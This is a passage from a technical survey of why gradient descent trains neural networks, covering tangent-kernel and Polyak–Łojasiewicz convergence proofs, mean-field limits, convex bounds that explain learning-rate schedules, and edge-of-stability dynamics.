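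The remaining step is to show that K hardly changes. K depends on the weights only through the activation patterns, and few of these change if the neurons move little. Du and colleagues prove that K's smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2 as long as no neuron moves further than a small distance proportional to δλ₀/n², where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The distance each neuron moves shrinks as 1/√m, so a large enough m keeps every neuron within this limit. The squared error then falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t). Du and colleagues also extend the result to gradient descent with finite steps.

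The required width is at least a constant times

n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

For a thousand examples, a 10 per cent chance of failure and the largest possible λ₀, which is ½, this is 1.6×10²² neurons before multiplying by the constant. Du and colleagues used only the simplest probability inequalities and expected that others could lower the figure. But *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) reports that the widths in this line of work are still typically high powers of the number of examples and the depth.

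### An inequality in place of convexity

The proof needs much less than a constant kernel. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, base their account on a variant of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality,

‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μL(w) for some μ > 0,

which means that the slope can be small only where the loss is small. Convergence follows in three lines. The descent lemma, with curvature at most M and a learning rate η of at most 1/M, gives the first, and the inequality gives the second:

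L(wₜ₊₁) ≤ L(wₜ) − (η/2)‖∇L(wₜ)‖²

L(wₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ημ/2)L(wₜ)

L(w_T) ≤ (1 − ημ/2)ᵀL(w₀).

The right-hand side of the last line goes to zero as the number of steps T grows, and the argument doesn't use convexity. Where the inequality holds, a zero gradient implies zero loss, so there are no saddles or bad minima. Liu and colleagues prove that it is enough for the inequality to hold in a ball around the starting point, with a radius of order 1/μ.

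The original inequality compares the gradient with how far the loss is above its global minimum, so checking it at a given point requires knowing that minimum. *Fit without fear* (2021) suggests this as a reason researchers had made little use of the inequality. The variant assumes that the lowest loss is zero, which suits a network large enough to fit its data perfectly.

For squared error, ‖∇L‖² is r·Kr, which is at least λ_min‖r‖², or 2λ_min L. The inequality therefore holds with μ = 2λ_min wherever the tangent kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive. With the loss ½(ab − 1)² there is only one example, so the kernel is the single number a² + b², and

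‖∇L‖² = (ab − 1)²(a² + b²) = 2(a² + b²)L.

The inequality holds with μ = 2 outside a circle of radius 1 around the origin. This region contains all the minima but not the saddle at the origin.

Liu and colleagues argue that convexity is the wrong tool for analysing such losses, even close to a minimum. A convex function's minima form a convex set, so every point on the straight line between two minima is also a minimum. The minima of ½(ab − 1)² lie on the curve ab = 1. Midway between the minima (1, 1) and (2, ½) is (1.5, 0.75), where the loss is about 0.008, and the loss is also above zero midway between minima that are much closer together. A network with more weights than examples usually has a curved surface of perfect fits, so its loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of them, but the inequality can still hold there.

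They also explain why extra weights help. K is singular (λ_min = 0) only if the n gradients ∇f(xᵢ; w) are linearly dependent. With p weights, this typically imposes p − n + 1 separate conditions on the weights. For the two-weight loss, there are two conditions on two weights, which only the origin satisfies. Each extra weight adds a condition, so the singular set becomes a smaller part of the space. For wide networks, they prove that the inequality holds around a random start, again because the kernel varies little there.

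### Lazy training and feature learning

The main objection to the tangent-kernel proofs is that they describe networks that learn too little. If each neuron's weights hardly change, the hidden layers respond to an input after training much as they did at the random start. Theorists call this *lazy* training, as opposed to *feature learning*, in which the hidden layers change to suit the data. Simon and colleagues point out that linearised networks cannot learn features and that theories based on them often overestimate how much data a real network needs.

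Which of the two happens depends on how the network's output is scaled as well as on its width. If a network multiplies the sum of its m neurons by 1/√m, a movement of size 1/√m in every neuron can add up to a change in the output that doesn't shrink as m grows. If it multiplies the sum by 1/m, each neuron has to move a fixed distance to have the same effect, however large m is. The second scaling is also a starting point for rules for adjusting the learning rate to the width.

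Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and others in which changing a multiplier on the output switches one network between the regimes. A student network with 200 ReLU neurons learns to match a teacher network with three. When the multiplier is 0.1, the student's weights grow a lot and gather around the teacher's three directions. When it is 30, the weights barely move, although the loss still drops.

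The lazy theory fits fine-tuning better than this suggests. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models are fine-tuned in a nearly linear regime. Pretraining, which produces the features, needs another explanation.

The scale of the starting weights also determines how close training begins to a saddle. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) considers hidden layers of width w and starting weights with variance w^(−γ). For large w, the starting point is almost certainly close to a global minimum and far from any saddle if γ is below 1, and close to a saddle if γ is above 1. The usual initialisation, with variance proportional to 1/w, is exactly on the boundary, at γ = 1.

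When the starting weights of a deep ReLU network are small, the saddle at the origin dominates early training. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) describes how gradient descent can then move from one saddle to another. The network is simple and sparse when gradient descent leaves a saddle. If that network can't fit the data, gradient descent approaches another saddle at a lower loss, leaves it with a slightly less sparse network, and repeats this until the fit is good enough. This favours simple solutions, but training also goes through slow periods that lazy training avoids.

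### A network as a distribution of neurons

A different infinite-width limit keeps feature learning. Here the network's output is (1/m) Σⱼ Φ(uⱼ), where uⱼ now holds all the weights of neuron j and Φ(uⱼ) is the function it contributes. The order of the neurons doesn't matter, so a distribution ρ over possible neurons describes the network completely, and the output is the average of Φ under ρ. As in Bach's infinitely wide networks, the loss is convex in ρ. Physicists call descriptions like this *mean field*, because each particle responds only to the distribution of all the others.

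Convexity in ρ does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach a global minimum, because gradient descent can't mix distributions. Mixing would gradually remove neurons from one place and add them in another, while gradient descent can only move existing neurons. It can therefore get stuck at a distribution that mixing would improve.

Let s(u) be the rate at which the loss would change if we added a small amount of neuron u. At a global minimum, s is zero at every neuron the network has and nowhere negative. Gradient descent moves each neuron down the slope of s, so it stops once s is flat at the existing neurons. It can therefore stop while s is negative somewhere else, where adding a neuron would lower the loss. The stationary points in Pilanci and Ergen's convex theory have the same defect when they lack an activation pattern that would lower the loss.

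Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved that a sufficiently spread-out initial distribution prevents this. Doubling all the weights of a ReLU neuron without a bias multiplies its contribution by four, and in general s(cu) = c²s(u) for any positive c. Suppose that, among vectors of length 1, s is lowest at v, where it equals −k for some positive k. A neuron at distance q from the origin along v then moves outwards at speed 2kq, so q grows in proportion to e^(2kt) while s stays the same. The distribution can't settle while this growth continues, so if it does settle, s can't be negative in any direction.

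Their theorem has these conditions:

- The penalty on the outputs is convex and smooth.
- Contributions scale as above, or are bounded and scale with the output weight alone, as for sigmoid neurons.
- The starting distribution leaves no gaps. In the ReLU-like case, it has to surround the origin, so that every path from a small sphere to a large one passes through it.
- A regularity condition holds that excludes some pathological functions.
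- The training flow converges.

Under these conditions, the limit is a global minimum. The ReLU's kink violates the smoothness assumptions, so Chizat and Bach replace each input weight θ by θ|θ|, which gives the same set of functions.

The last condition is the most awkward, because the theorem assumes that training converges and proves only that the limit is a global minimum. Chizat and Bach regard a flow that never converges as unlikely but could not rule it out. The theorem also gives no rate, and a finite network can't meet the condition that its neurons surround the origin. Still, their experiments suggest that modest widths can be enough. When a ReLU network with 4 neurons and two-dimensional inputs generated the labels, training failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100. On several synthetic problems, gradient descent needed only slightly more neurons than the target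 had. Fixing neurons on a grid and training only their output weights is a convex problem, but the number of neurons it needs grows exponentially with the dimension.

For years the theorem did not cover the activations that current language models use. Petit and colleagues extended it in 2026 to smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU, and to a single attention layer with infinitely many heads. They still assume convergence and treat one layer at a time. In deep residual networks, depth can supply some of the averaging. Chaintron, in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, considers networks with L blocks of M neurons, in which every neuron's contribution is divided by LM. The total number of contributions can be large even if each block is narrow. Simon and colleagues report that as L grows under this kind of scaling, the signal comes to change smoothly from layer to layer. Theorists can study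 this limit, but its existence does not prove that training reaches a global minimum.

### Finite networks and large datasets

Language models are not wide relative to their data. The DeepSeek model from the background section had about 80 training tokens per weight. Even if each token supplied only one number to fit, the tangent kernel would have 45 trillion rows but a rank of at most 552 billion, so nearly 99 per cent of its eigenvalues would be zero. Then μ = 2λ_min would also be zero, and the inequality would be trivial. The loss also cannot reach zero, because the same words can have more than one continuation.

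Liu and colleagues raised this objection themselves. They propose that the inequality holds only while the loss is above some threshold, and that training stops before the loss reaches it. Much the same proof then shows that gradient descent converges approximately. This is plausible because the argument needs r·Kr to be large only for the residuals that occur during training, which may lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. But it is a conjecture that real models satisfy the condition, and the theory does not predict the threshold.

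Another response is to look for proofs that don't require very large widths. Petit and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that a general theory of global training for finite nonlinear networks "remains elusive". A month later, Wang proved a weaker result for a much broader class of networks, including transformers with many layers, subject to a condition on their width. In these networks, gradient descent reaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point from almost every starting point. The allowed learning rate depends on the depth and on the narrowest parts of the network, whereas in the kernel proofs it depends on the largest width. The weights don't have to stay near their starting values.

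Wang's proof uses a version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality in which μ varies from point to point. The proof requires activations, such as tanh or GELU, that have a convergent power series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume, like a curve in a plane. This lets Wang show that μ is positive at almost every setting of the weights. Any stationary point where μ is positive is a global minimum.

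But a positive μ can be extremely small. For ½(ab − 1)², μ is 2(a² + b²), which is positive everywhere except at the saddle but only 0.0004 at (0.01, 0.01). For the eight-layer loss |u⁸ − 1|², the ratio of the squared gradient to the loss is about 2.6×10⁻¹² at u = 0.1, where gradient descent needs hundreds of thousands of steps to get away. The kernel proofs avoid this problem by keeping μ above a fixed value throughout training, which requires enormous widths.

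## The view that training behaves as if the loss were convex

Theorists can also take a guarantee proved only for convex losses and check whether real training follows it. This approach doesn't need very wide networks or a loss that reaches zero. It has worked best for learning-rate schedules, where the convex guarantee matches the shape of real loss curves surprisingly well.

### The basic bound for SGD

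The guarantee assumes that the loss L is convex and that the expected squared length of a batch gradient never exceeds G². It does not assume bounded curvature, so the loss may have kinks. Let w* be a minimum, D the distance from the starting weights w₁ to w*, and gₜ the batch gradient at step t. After the step wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜgₜ, the squared distance to w* is

‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² = ‖wₜ − w*‖² − 2ηₜ gₜ·(wₜ − w*) + ηₜ²‖gₜ‖².

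The batch gradient equals ∇L(wₜ) on average, and for a convex loss

∇L(wₜ)·(wₜ − w*) ≥ L(wₜ) − L(w*).

In expectation, each step therefore reduces the squared distance by at least 2ηₜ(L(wₜ) − L(w*)) − ηₜ²G². The squared distance starts at D² and can't fall below zero, so adding up T steps gives

2 Σ ηₜ(L(wₜ) − L(w*)) ≤ D² + G² Σ ηₜ².

Dividing by 2Σηₜ bounds the average excess loss, with each step weighted by its learning rate:

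D²/(2Σηₜ) + G²Σηₜ²/(2Σηₜ).

With a constant rate η, the bound is D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2. As in the SGD bound for smooth losses, a larger η shrinks the first term and increases the second. The best rate is η = D/(G√T), which gives a bound of DG/√T. For D = G = 1 and 10,000 steps, both the best rate and the bound are 0.01. Unlike the guarantee for general smooth functions, this bound limits the loss itself and not just the gradient.

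### From the average to the last step

The basic bound applies to the average loss over a run, and also to the loss of the averaged weights, but engineers normally keep the weights from the last step. Defazio, Cutkosky and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules and Further Refinements*, proved a last-iterate bound, which is a guarantee on the loss at the final step, for any schedule. Write Sₖ for the sum of the learning rates from step k to the end, and Qₖ for the sum of their squares. The expected value of L(w_T) − L(w*) is then at most

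D²/(2S₁) + G²Q₁/(2S₁) + (G²/2) Σₖ (ηₖ/Sₖ₊₁)(Qₖ/Sₖ),

where k runs from 1 to T − 1. The parts with D² and Q₁ are the basic bound again. The remaining sum is the price of keeping the last weights instead of an average. In it, ηₖ/Sₖ₊₁ compares the rate at step k with all the rates still to come, and Qₖ/Sₖ is an average of the rates from step k onwards. The sum is large if the run is still taking long steps when few steps are left.

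With a constant rate η, Qₖ/Sₖ is always η and ηₖ/Sₖ₊₁ is 1/(T − k). The sum is therefore η times

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1),

which grows like the logarithm of T. For 10,000 steps it is about 9.8, and the last 2,000 steps account for 8.2 of that. With D = G = 1 and the best constant rate, about 0.003, the bound is about 0.033, more than three times the bound for the average.

Now suppose the rate falls linearly to zero over the last 2,000 steps. Toward the end of the run, the average Qₖ/Sₖ shrinks too and cancels the growth of ηₖ/Sₖ₊₁. The last 2,000 steps now contribute about 1.3 times the peak rate instead of 8.2, and the first 8,000 contribute 1.9 instead of 1.6. The new total depends on the share of the run spent on cooldown but hardly on the length of the run, so the logarithm of T disappears.

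Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, derived a formula for this schedule that gives about 0.027. The formula is looser than necessary because it counts one logarithm at twice its value. Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, give a sharper formula that yields about 0.022 from the same last-iterate bound. The table uses their formulas for the schedules that end at zero, again with D = G = 1 and 10,000 steps.

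| Schedule | Best peak rate | Bound on the final excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0030 | 0.033 |
| Constant, then linear cooldown over the last 20% | 0.0051 | 0.022 |
| Cosine curve to zero | 0.0097 | 0.021 |
| Linear decay to zero | 0.0100 | 0.020 |

Defazio and colleagues also prove a sharper bound for linear decay, DG/√T, or 0.01. No method can guarantee less for this class of losses. Linear decay works because it acts like averaging the weights. The gradient from halfway through a run affects only half of the weights in an average, and linear decay gives that gradient half the peak learning rate.

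### Schedules in practice

Defazio and colleagues compared schedules on ten deep-learning tasks, tuning the learning rate separately for each schedule. Linear decay after a warmup matched or beat the cosine schedule on every task except an image transformer. A constant rate did much worse on most tasks. On ImageNet, for example, its test error was 33.0 per cent, against 23.1 per cent for both linear decay and cosine.

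They also used the bound to design schedules for particular tasks. The method records the gradient lengths in one run and computes the schedule that would minimise the bound for those lengths. If the early gradients are long, the new schedule begins with a warmup. These schedules beat linear decay on five of the ten tasks but failed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On those two datasets, the network fits the training data perfectly near the end of training, so the gradients shrink towards zero. The computed schedule then raises the learning rate so sharply that training diverges.

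Schaipp and colleagues compared the bound with the loss curves of a 210-million-parameter language model of the Llama type. They set D and G to 1 and did not try to match the actual loss values, so the comparison concerns only the shape of the curves. With a constant learning rate followed by a cooldown, the model's loss falls slowly for most of the run and then drops suddenly when the cooldown starts, and the bound does the same. In both the bound and the real runs, this schedule and the cosine schedule reach similar final losses, and cosine needs about twice the peak learning rate. The older kind of bound, on the best loss so far, does not resemble the real curves.

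An upper bound could have this shape by accident, so Schaipp and colleagues also computed lower bounds by constructing worst-case convex functions for runs of 60 steps. The drop also appears in these lower bounds and in ordinary gradient descent on a kinked convex loss with two weights.

The loss |w|, with a single weight w, shows why lowering the learning rate can reduce the loss. Its gradient has length 1 everywhere except at the minimum. At a constant rate of 0.01, a run that reaches w = 0.005 keeps jumping between −0.005 and 0.005, so the loss never improves. Once the rate starts to fall, the jumps get shorter and the weight settles near zero. Schaipp and colleagues found that the drop in the bound is clearly visible only if the gradients do not shrink to zero during training. In a language model, batch noise can keep the gradients from shrinking to zero even if the loss has no kinks.

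### Using the bound to choose learning rates

Schaipp and colleagues then used the bound to set learning rates for new runs. Suppose a team has tuned the rate for 50,000 steps and decides to train for longer. The best rate for a longer run is lower, but the team wants to keep the steps it has already taken. According to the bound, from the point where the first cooldown would have begun, the team should multiply the rate by 0.525 for a run twice as long and by 0.375 for one four times as long.

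They tested this on models with 124 million and 210 million parameters. The lower rate reduced the final validation loss by about 0.01 compared with continuing at the old rate. Getting the same improvement by training longer would have taken about 6 per cent more steps for the 100,000-step run and about 7 per cent more for the 200,000-step run.

The bound can also convert the best learning rate for one schedule into the best rate for another, because D and G scale both rates by the same factor and cancel in the ratio. It predicts that the best rate for full linear decay is roughly twice that for a 20 per cent cooldown. In a sweep with the 124-million-parameter model, the measured ratios matched the theoretical curve almost perfectly across cooldown lengths. Linear decay reached a loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with a 20 per cent cooldown.

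These gains are small, but they come from a formula that involves no network. The theorem is about SGD, while the language models were trained with AdamW, so the theorem can't explain why one optimiser does better than another. Schaipp and colleagues write that they have no explanation for why a convex theory fits these non-convex problems.

### Fitting the constants

To predict actual loss values from the last-iterate bound, an engineer needs D, G and the lowest loss, none of which is known before training. Bu and colleagues keep the form of the bound but choose these three numbers to fit the observed losses. They explicitly give up the physical meaning of D and G as a distance and a gradient length, and the inequality becomes an approximate equation.

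They fitted the equation to the first half of a run and used it to predict the second half. The runs included ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on ImageNet with SGD and AdamW, and GPT-2 trained with AdamW and a version of Muon. R², the share of the variation in the loss that the equation accounts for, was at least 0.95 in every case. A high R² is easy to get on a falling curve, so the results are more impressive for runs in which the loss dropped during a cooldown, or rose and fell with a cyclic learning rate. In those runs, the predicted curve followed the schedule.

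The convex theory predicts that the excess loss at the end of a run of T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, if the schedule ends in a suitable decay and the peak learning rate is c/√T for some constant c. The final loss is therefore a straight line when plotted against 1/√T. Bu and colleagues tested this with 240 runs of GPT-2-type models, from 100 to 500,000 steps long. The points lay close to straight lines for runs longer than about 2,500 steps. Lines fitted to short runs predicted the losses of runs up to about 80 times as long. The best c for a model with 0.1 billion parameters also worked for one with 7 billion.

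The rule also fits the published runs behind Chinchilla, a study of how to divide computation between model size and data, with an R² of at least 0.978 for 15 model sizes. But some of the fitted losses for unlimited training are implausible. The fitted loss is 2.016 for the model with 3.0 billion parameters and 2.053 for the one with 12.6 billion, so the smaller model would eventually reach a lower loss than one four times its size. The fit for the larger model rests on only three runs. The rule is more reliable for interpolating between training lengths, or extending them moderately, than for estimating the lowest loss a model can reach.

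Training without a schedule gives similar results. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) replaces learning-rate decay with a form of averaging. After an initial period, its loss curves closely follow the convex 1/√t rate, where t is the step number. The early losses of a 500-million-parameter model predicted the losses for the rest of its 500-billion-token run almost exactly.

In *Universal scaling law* (November 2026), Bu, Han and colleagues extended the method from final losses to whole loss curves. They rescale each curve so that training runs from 0 to 1 and the final excess loss is 1. If all the models train on the same number of tokens per parameter, with suitably scaled learning rates and weight decay, the curves for models of different sizes nearly coincide. The convex bound gives a formula for this common curve, which depends on the schedule. The final loss comes from a separate power law fitted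 to smaller models.

Models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters were enough to forecast the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5 per cent throughout its training. The largest model tested was Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active for any one token. The forecast used much smaller models, the first 3 of MAI-Base-2's 95 checkpoints, and Microsoft's power law for the final loss. It was off by at most 0.68 per cent on the other 92 checkpoints, although it extrapolated to about 130 times as much computation.

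Convexity explains only part of this. The theory does not predict how the final loss depends on model size, so the method needs the power law. The curves can also coincide when the learning rate does not follow the convex rule. MAI-Base-2 and the smaller models in its family used a peak rate proportional to T^(−0.573), and in another collection of models the effective rate was proportional to 1/T. Bu, Han and colleagues note that keeping the product of learning rate, weight decay and training length fixed is enough for the curves to coincide.

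### How the learning rate should change with training length

According to the convex theory, the best peak learning rate is proportional to T^(−α), where T is the training length and α = 0.5. Published estimates of α vary widely. Bu, Xu and Mao list 0.125 from one study and values of 0.32, 0.38, 0.42, 0.65 and 0.70 from another, while some published rules do not depend on training length, which amounts to α = 0. If a run is made 100 times as long, the rate falls to 10 per cent of its old value with α = 0.5, to 56 per cent with α = 0.125, and to 4 per cent with α = 0.70.

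The bound suggests one reason α is hard to measure. For a given schedule, the excess loss has the form A/η + Bη, where A and B don't depend on the rate η. Doubling the best rate halves A/η and doubles Bη, so the total rises by only 25 per cent. The excess is usually a small part of a language model's loss, so the change can be hard to distinguish from the effect of a different random seed. The studies also differ in their models, data and batch sizes.

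For the same reason, the straight lines found by Bu, Xu and Mao are weak evidence for α = 0.5. In the convex theory, a peak rate of c/√T gives a straight line for every c. The lines should differ only in slope and meet at the same lowest loss as T grows. Bu, Xu and Mao chose the best c by comparing the losses that the fitted lines approach as T grows, so the lines did not meet. The 1/√T rule is a reasonable starting point for a longer run, but a team that can do a few trial runs has good reason to check it. A separate theory, based on how the signals scale, covers the transfer of learning rates between networks of different widths.

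### Convexity along the path

The derivation of the basic bound uses convexity only once, in the inequality

∇L(wₜ)·(wₜ − w*) ≥ L(wₜ) − L(w*).

The inequality has to hold only at the weights that training visits, and only for one minimum w*. A loss such as ½(ab − 1)² can satisfy this and still be far from convex elsewhere. From (2, 1), very small steps lead to the minimum near (1.82, 0.55). At the start of that path, the left-hand side is about 1.08 and the right-hand side is 0.5, so the inequality holds. It fails at the saddle (0, 0), but this path never goes there. For the last-iterate bound, the inequality must also hold with the weights from other steps of the run in place of w*, as Bu, Xu and Mao explain.

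In *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-convex Path*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested the inequality on three kinds of image classifier, trained by plain SGD until the loss was nearly zero. They used each run's final weights as w* and summed each side of the inequality over each pass through the data. The inequality held throughout training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and after the first few passes on CIFAR-10.

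This test favours the hypothesis because w* is the end of the same run. The movement from any step to the end is the sum of the remaining steps, each of which follows a negative gradient, so the gradients must point away from the endpoint on average, at least over the rest of the run. The result is still informative because the inequality also requires the alignment to be large enough compared with the loss.

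Tran and colleagues took w* from a previous training run instead. They divided the sum of the left-hand side over all steps by the sum of the right-hand side. For a convex loss this ratio is at least 1. If it is a smaller positive number K, the basic bound still holds but is 1/K times as large. The results varied widely:

- For CIFAR-10, the ratio was above 1 with AdamW and stayed above 0.5 with momentum SGD.
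- For BERT, it was below 1 but above 0.1, so the guarantee could be up to ten times weaker.
- For GPT-2, it was negative with both optimisers, and the convex argument fails completely.
- ImageNet showed a similar lack of convexity.

Tran and colleagues also checked convexity between successive steps, and found that the loss looked convex on average for GPT-2 but not for ImageNet. The loss can therefore look convex over short stretches of the training path even if its gradients do not point away from the chosen minimum.

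GPT-2 and ImageNet are also among the cases where Bu, Xu and Mao's fitted equation worked well. The training runs differed, but the comparison makes it hard to treat a good fit as evidence that the inequality behind the bound holds, since the formula may work for a different reason.

Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, reached a more favourable result for a small image classifier and a language model with 160 million parameters. After warmup, the gradient pointed away from the final weights at nearly every step they sampled. AdamW's steps were also positively aligned with the negative gradient, which makes a theorem about SGD more relevant to these runs. But they required the ratio only to be positive, not at least 1, and like Zhou and colleagues they took w* from the end of the same run. The choice of w* may account for much of the disagreement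 with Tran and colleagues. A network has many equivalent minima, and there is no reason to expect a run to move towards the one that an earlier run found.

### The river valley

Another explanation of cooldown, a geometric one, comes from *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024), which conjectures that the loss of a language model resembles a valley with steep sides and a river that descends gently along the bottom. In this picture, a high learning rate moves the weights quickly downstream, but noise keeps the loss high by bouncing them between the slopes. When the learning rate falls, the weights sink towards the river, and the loss drops to reflect the progress they had already made.

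In the formal version, the gradient at each point on the river lies along the direction of lowest curvature, and the curvature in every other direction is much higher. Wen and colleagues prove that, for a straight river and small enough learning rates, the expected loss has two parts. One is the height of the river, which depends on how far the run has travelled and therefore on the sum of the learning rates. The other is the run's height above the river, which is proportional to the current learning rate and to the variance of the noise.

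They tested the picture on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They evaluated the loss along the straight line between the weights of two checkpoints from the constant-rate phase, at 20 and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would between opposite sides of a valley. It fell smoothly along the line from the start of a cooldown to its end. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) plotted the loss over planes and also found a valley at the start of cooldown, but only a basin at the end.

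All of this is consistent with the convex account. Convexity would lead us to expect a loss that dips between two points. The simplest river valley in Wen and colleagues' paper, ½γx₁² − x₂, is a convex function. They also explain the steep sides with a toy language in which a model predicts people's names from their cities. Cities where almost everyone has the same name produce flat directions, and cities with many names produce steep ones. That loss is also convex, because the model is a form of logistic regression. However, the general theory allows the river to bend, which a convex loss would restrict.

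Both accounts also lead to a similar rule for schedules, in which progress depends on the sum of the learning rates and the remaining error depends on how the rate falls at the end. An experiment in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) is consistent with both accounts. The runs branched from one model trained at a constant rate and then reduced the rate at different speeds. For the same sum of learning rates, faster decay gave a lower validation loss, although the benefit levelled off.

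The river valley picture also includes claims about direction, and Belloni and colleagues tested some of them. In both of their models, the path lay more in high-curvature directions early in the cooldown than just before the cooldown, and the sharpness rose as the learning rate fell. The convex bound can't explain this because it doesn't include directions. But the same pattern in an image classifier suggests that uncertainty about the next word doesn't fully explain the valley.

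The two accounts have different implications for the constant phase. In Wen and colleagues' theorem, the height above the river depends only on the latest learning rate, so a high rate earlier in the run adds nothing to that height once the cooldown is over. They therefore recommend keeping the rate high for as long as possible. In the convex bound, a high rate earlier in the run still adds to the final error, and the best rate falls as the run gets longer. When Schaipp and colleagues extended their runs, lowering the rate partway through improved the final loss by only about 0.01, a small difference that favours the convex bound.

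## The view that the motion of gradient descent needs its own theory

The convex bound depends on the learning rates and a few constants, and leaves out how the curvature of the loss changes during training. Some researchers measure that curvature as training proceeds and try to derive gradient descent's path. They have found that the learning rate is closely linked to the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian), but not in the way most textbook proofs assume.

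### The limit on sharpness

On a quadratic function of many weights, the displacement from the minimum splits into components along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and each component changes as the displacement does on the parabola in the background section. Gradient descent is therefore stable only if the sharpness is below 2/η. The descent lemma leads to the same limit for other smooth functions.

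For the loss ½(ab − 1)², the limit on the learning rate depends on which minimum the run approaches. At the minimum (t, 1/t), the Hessian has diagonal entries 1/t² and t², and both off-diagonal entries are 1. Its determinant is zero, so its eigenvalues are 0 and t² + 1/t². The learning rate must therefore be below 2/(t² + 1/t²), which is 1 at t = 1 and about 0.02 at t = 10.

Gradient descent can still converge when it starts where the sharpness exceeds the limit. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, and the minimum (5, 0.2) has a sharpness of 25. In a run that starts nearby at (5, 0.21), the error ab − 1 changes sign at every step and at first grows by half each time. The loss rises from 0.001 to 8.4 in 12 steps. Then the oscillations shrink, and the run settles near (3.57, 0.28), where the sharpness is 12.8. The oscillation moves the run towards flatter minima because each step multiplies a² −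 b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², and a smaller a² − b² means a flatter minimum when a is larger than b, as it is here.

### Training at the edge of stability

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness of networks during full-batch gradient descent. One network had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a learning rate of 2/600, its sharpness rose almost continuously but stayed below the limit of 600. The researchers call this rise *progressive sharpening*. With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200. The weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked.

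On a quadratic, the run would have diverged, but here the sharpness stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of training. The loss went up and down over short periods but kept falling over longer ones. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the *edge of stability*. They found it with squared error and cross-entropy, in fully connected and convolutional networks, and in a small transformer. With two common kinds of momentum, the sharpness levelled off at the limit for each kind. In another run, they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit, which shows that the higher learning rate had been holding it down.

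Many convergence proofs assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout training. A small enough learning rate would make this true, but training would be very slow. When Cohen and colleagues trained VGG, a standard image classifier, with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To remain stable throughout, the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a learning rate of 0.16. The assumption therefore excludes the learning rates engineers would want to use.

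Constantly adjusting the learning rate to the sharpness does not help either. A classical rule sets the learning rate to 1 divided by the current sharpness, which ensures the loss falls at every step. Cohen and colleagues found that this rule did much worse than a fixed rate of 1 divided by the initial sharpness, even though the fixed rate often made the loss rise.

### Self-stabilisation

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why these runs do not diverge. Suppose that the weights oscillate around a point w̄ along the steepest direction u, at a distance x that changes sign at every step. With S for the sharpness, the gradient is approximately

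∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄).

The middle term causes the oscillation. The last term comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out. It adds −½ηx²∇S to each update, a gradient step that lowers the sharpness. This term has the same sign on both sides of w̄, so its effect accumulates while the oscillation cancels out.

A small change to the river valley from the previous section shows the whole cycle. The simplest valley, ½γx₁² − x₂, has the same steepness everywhere. The loss

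L = ½zx² − z − v

describes a valley that gets steeper as z increases, while v is a second downhill direction that leaves the steepness unchanged. Near the valley floor, at x = 0, the sharpness is about z. Gradient descent updates the three weights by

x ← (1 − ηz)x,

z ← z + η(1 − ½x²),

v ← v + η.

With η = 0.01, the limit on the sharpness z is 200. While x is small, z increases by about 0.01 per step. Once z passes 200, the swings in x grow, and at z = 201 they double about every 70 steps. When x² exceeds 2, z starts to fall. After z drops below 200, the swings shrink and the cycle begins again. If x is 0.01 when z reaches 200, z takes about 300 steps to climb to 203 and about 120 to drop to 197. Throughout, v keeps increasing, so the loss falls in the long run.

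Damian and colleagues derive similar equations for general losses. They write α = −∇L·∇S for the rate at which the loss gradient pushes the sharpness up, and β for ‖∇S‖². The two effects balance when x² = 2α/β. The equations are equivalent to a standard model of predators and prey, in which a large predator population reduces the prey and then declines. Damian and colleagues prove that the run stays close to the path of gradient descent with the added constraint S ≤ 2/η under certain conditions, including that the sharpness would otherwise keep rising along that path and that only one eigenvalue is near the limit.

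The run on ½(ab − 1)² ended with the sharpness far below the limit of 2/η because nothing pushes the sharpness back up near that function's minima. In deep networks, the final sharpness is usually just below the limit. Zhu and colleagues constructed their simple function to reproduce this smaller gap, and proved why the gap occurs for that function.

### Central flows

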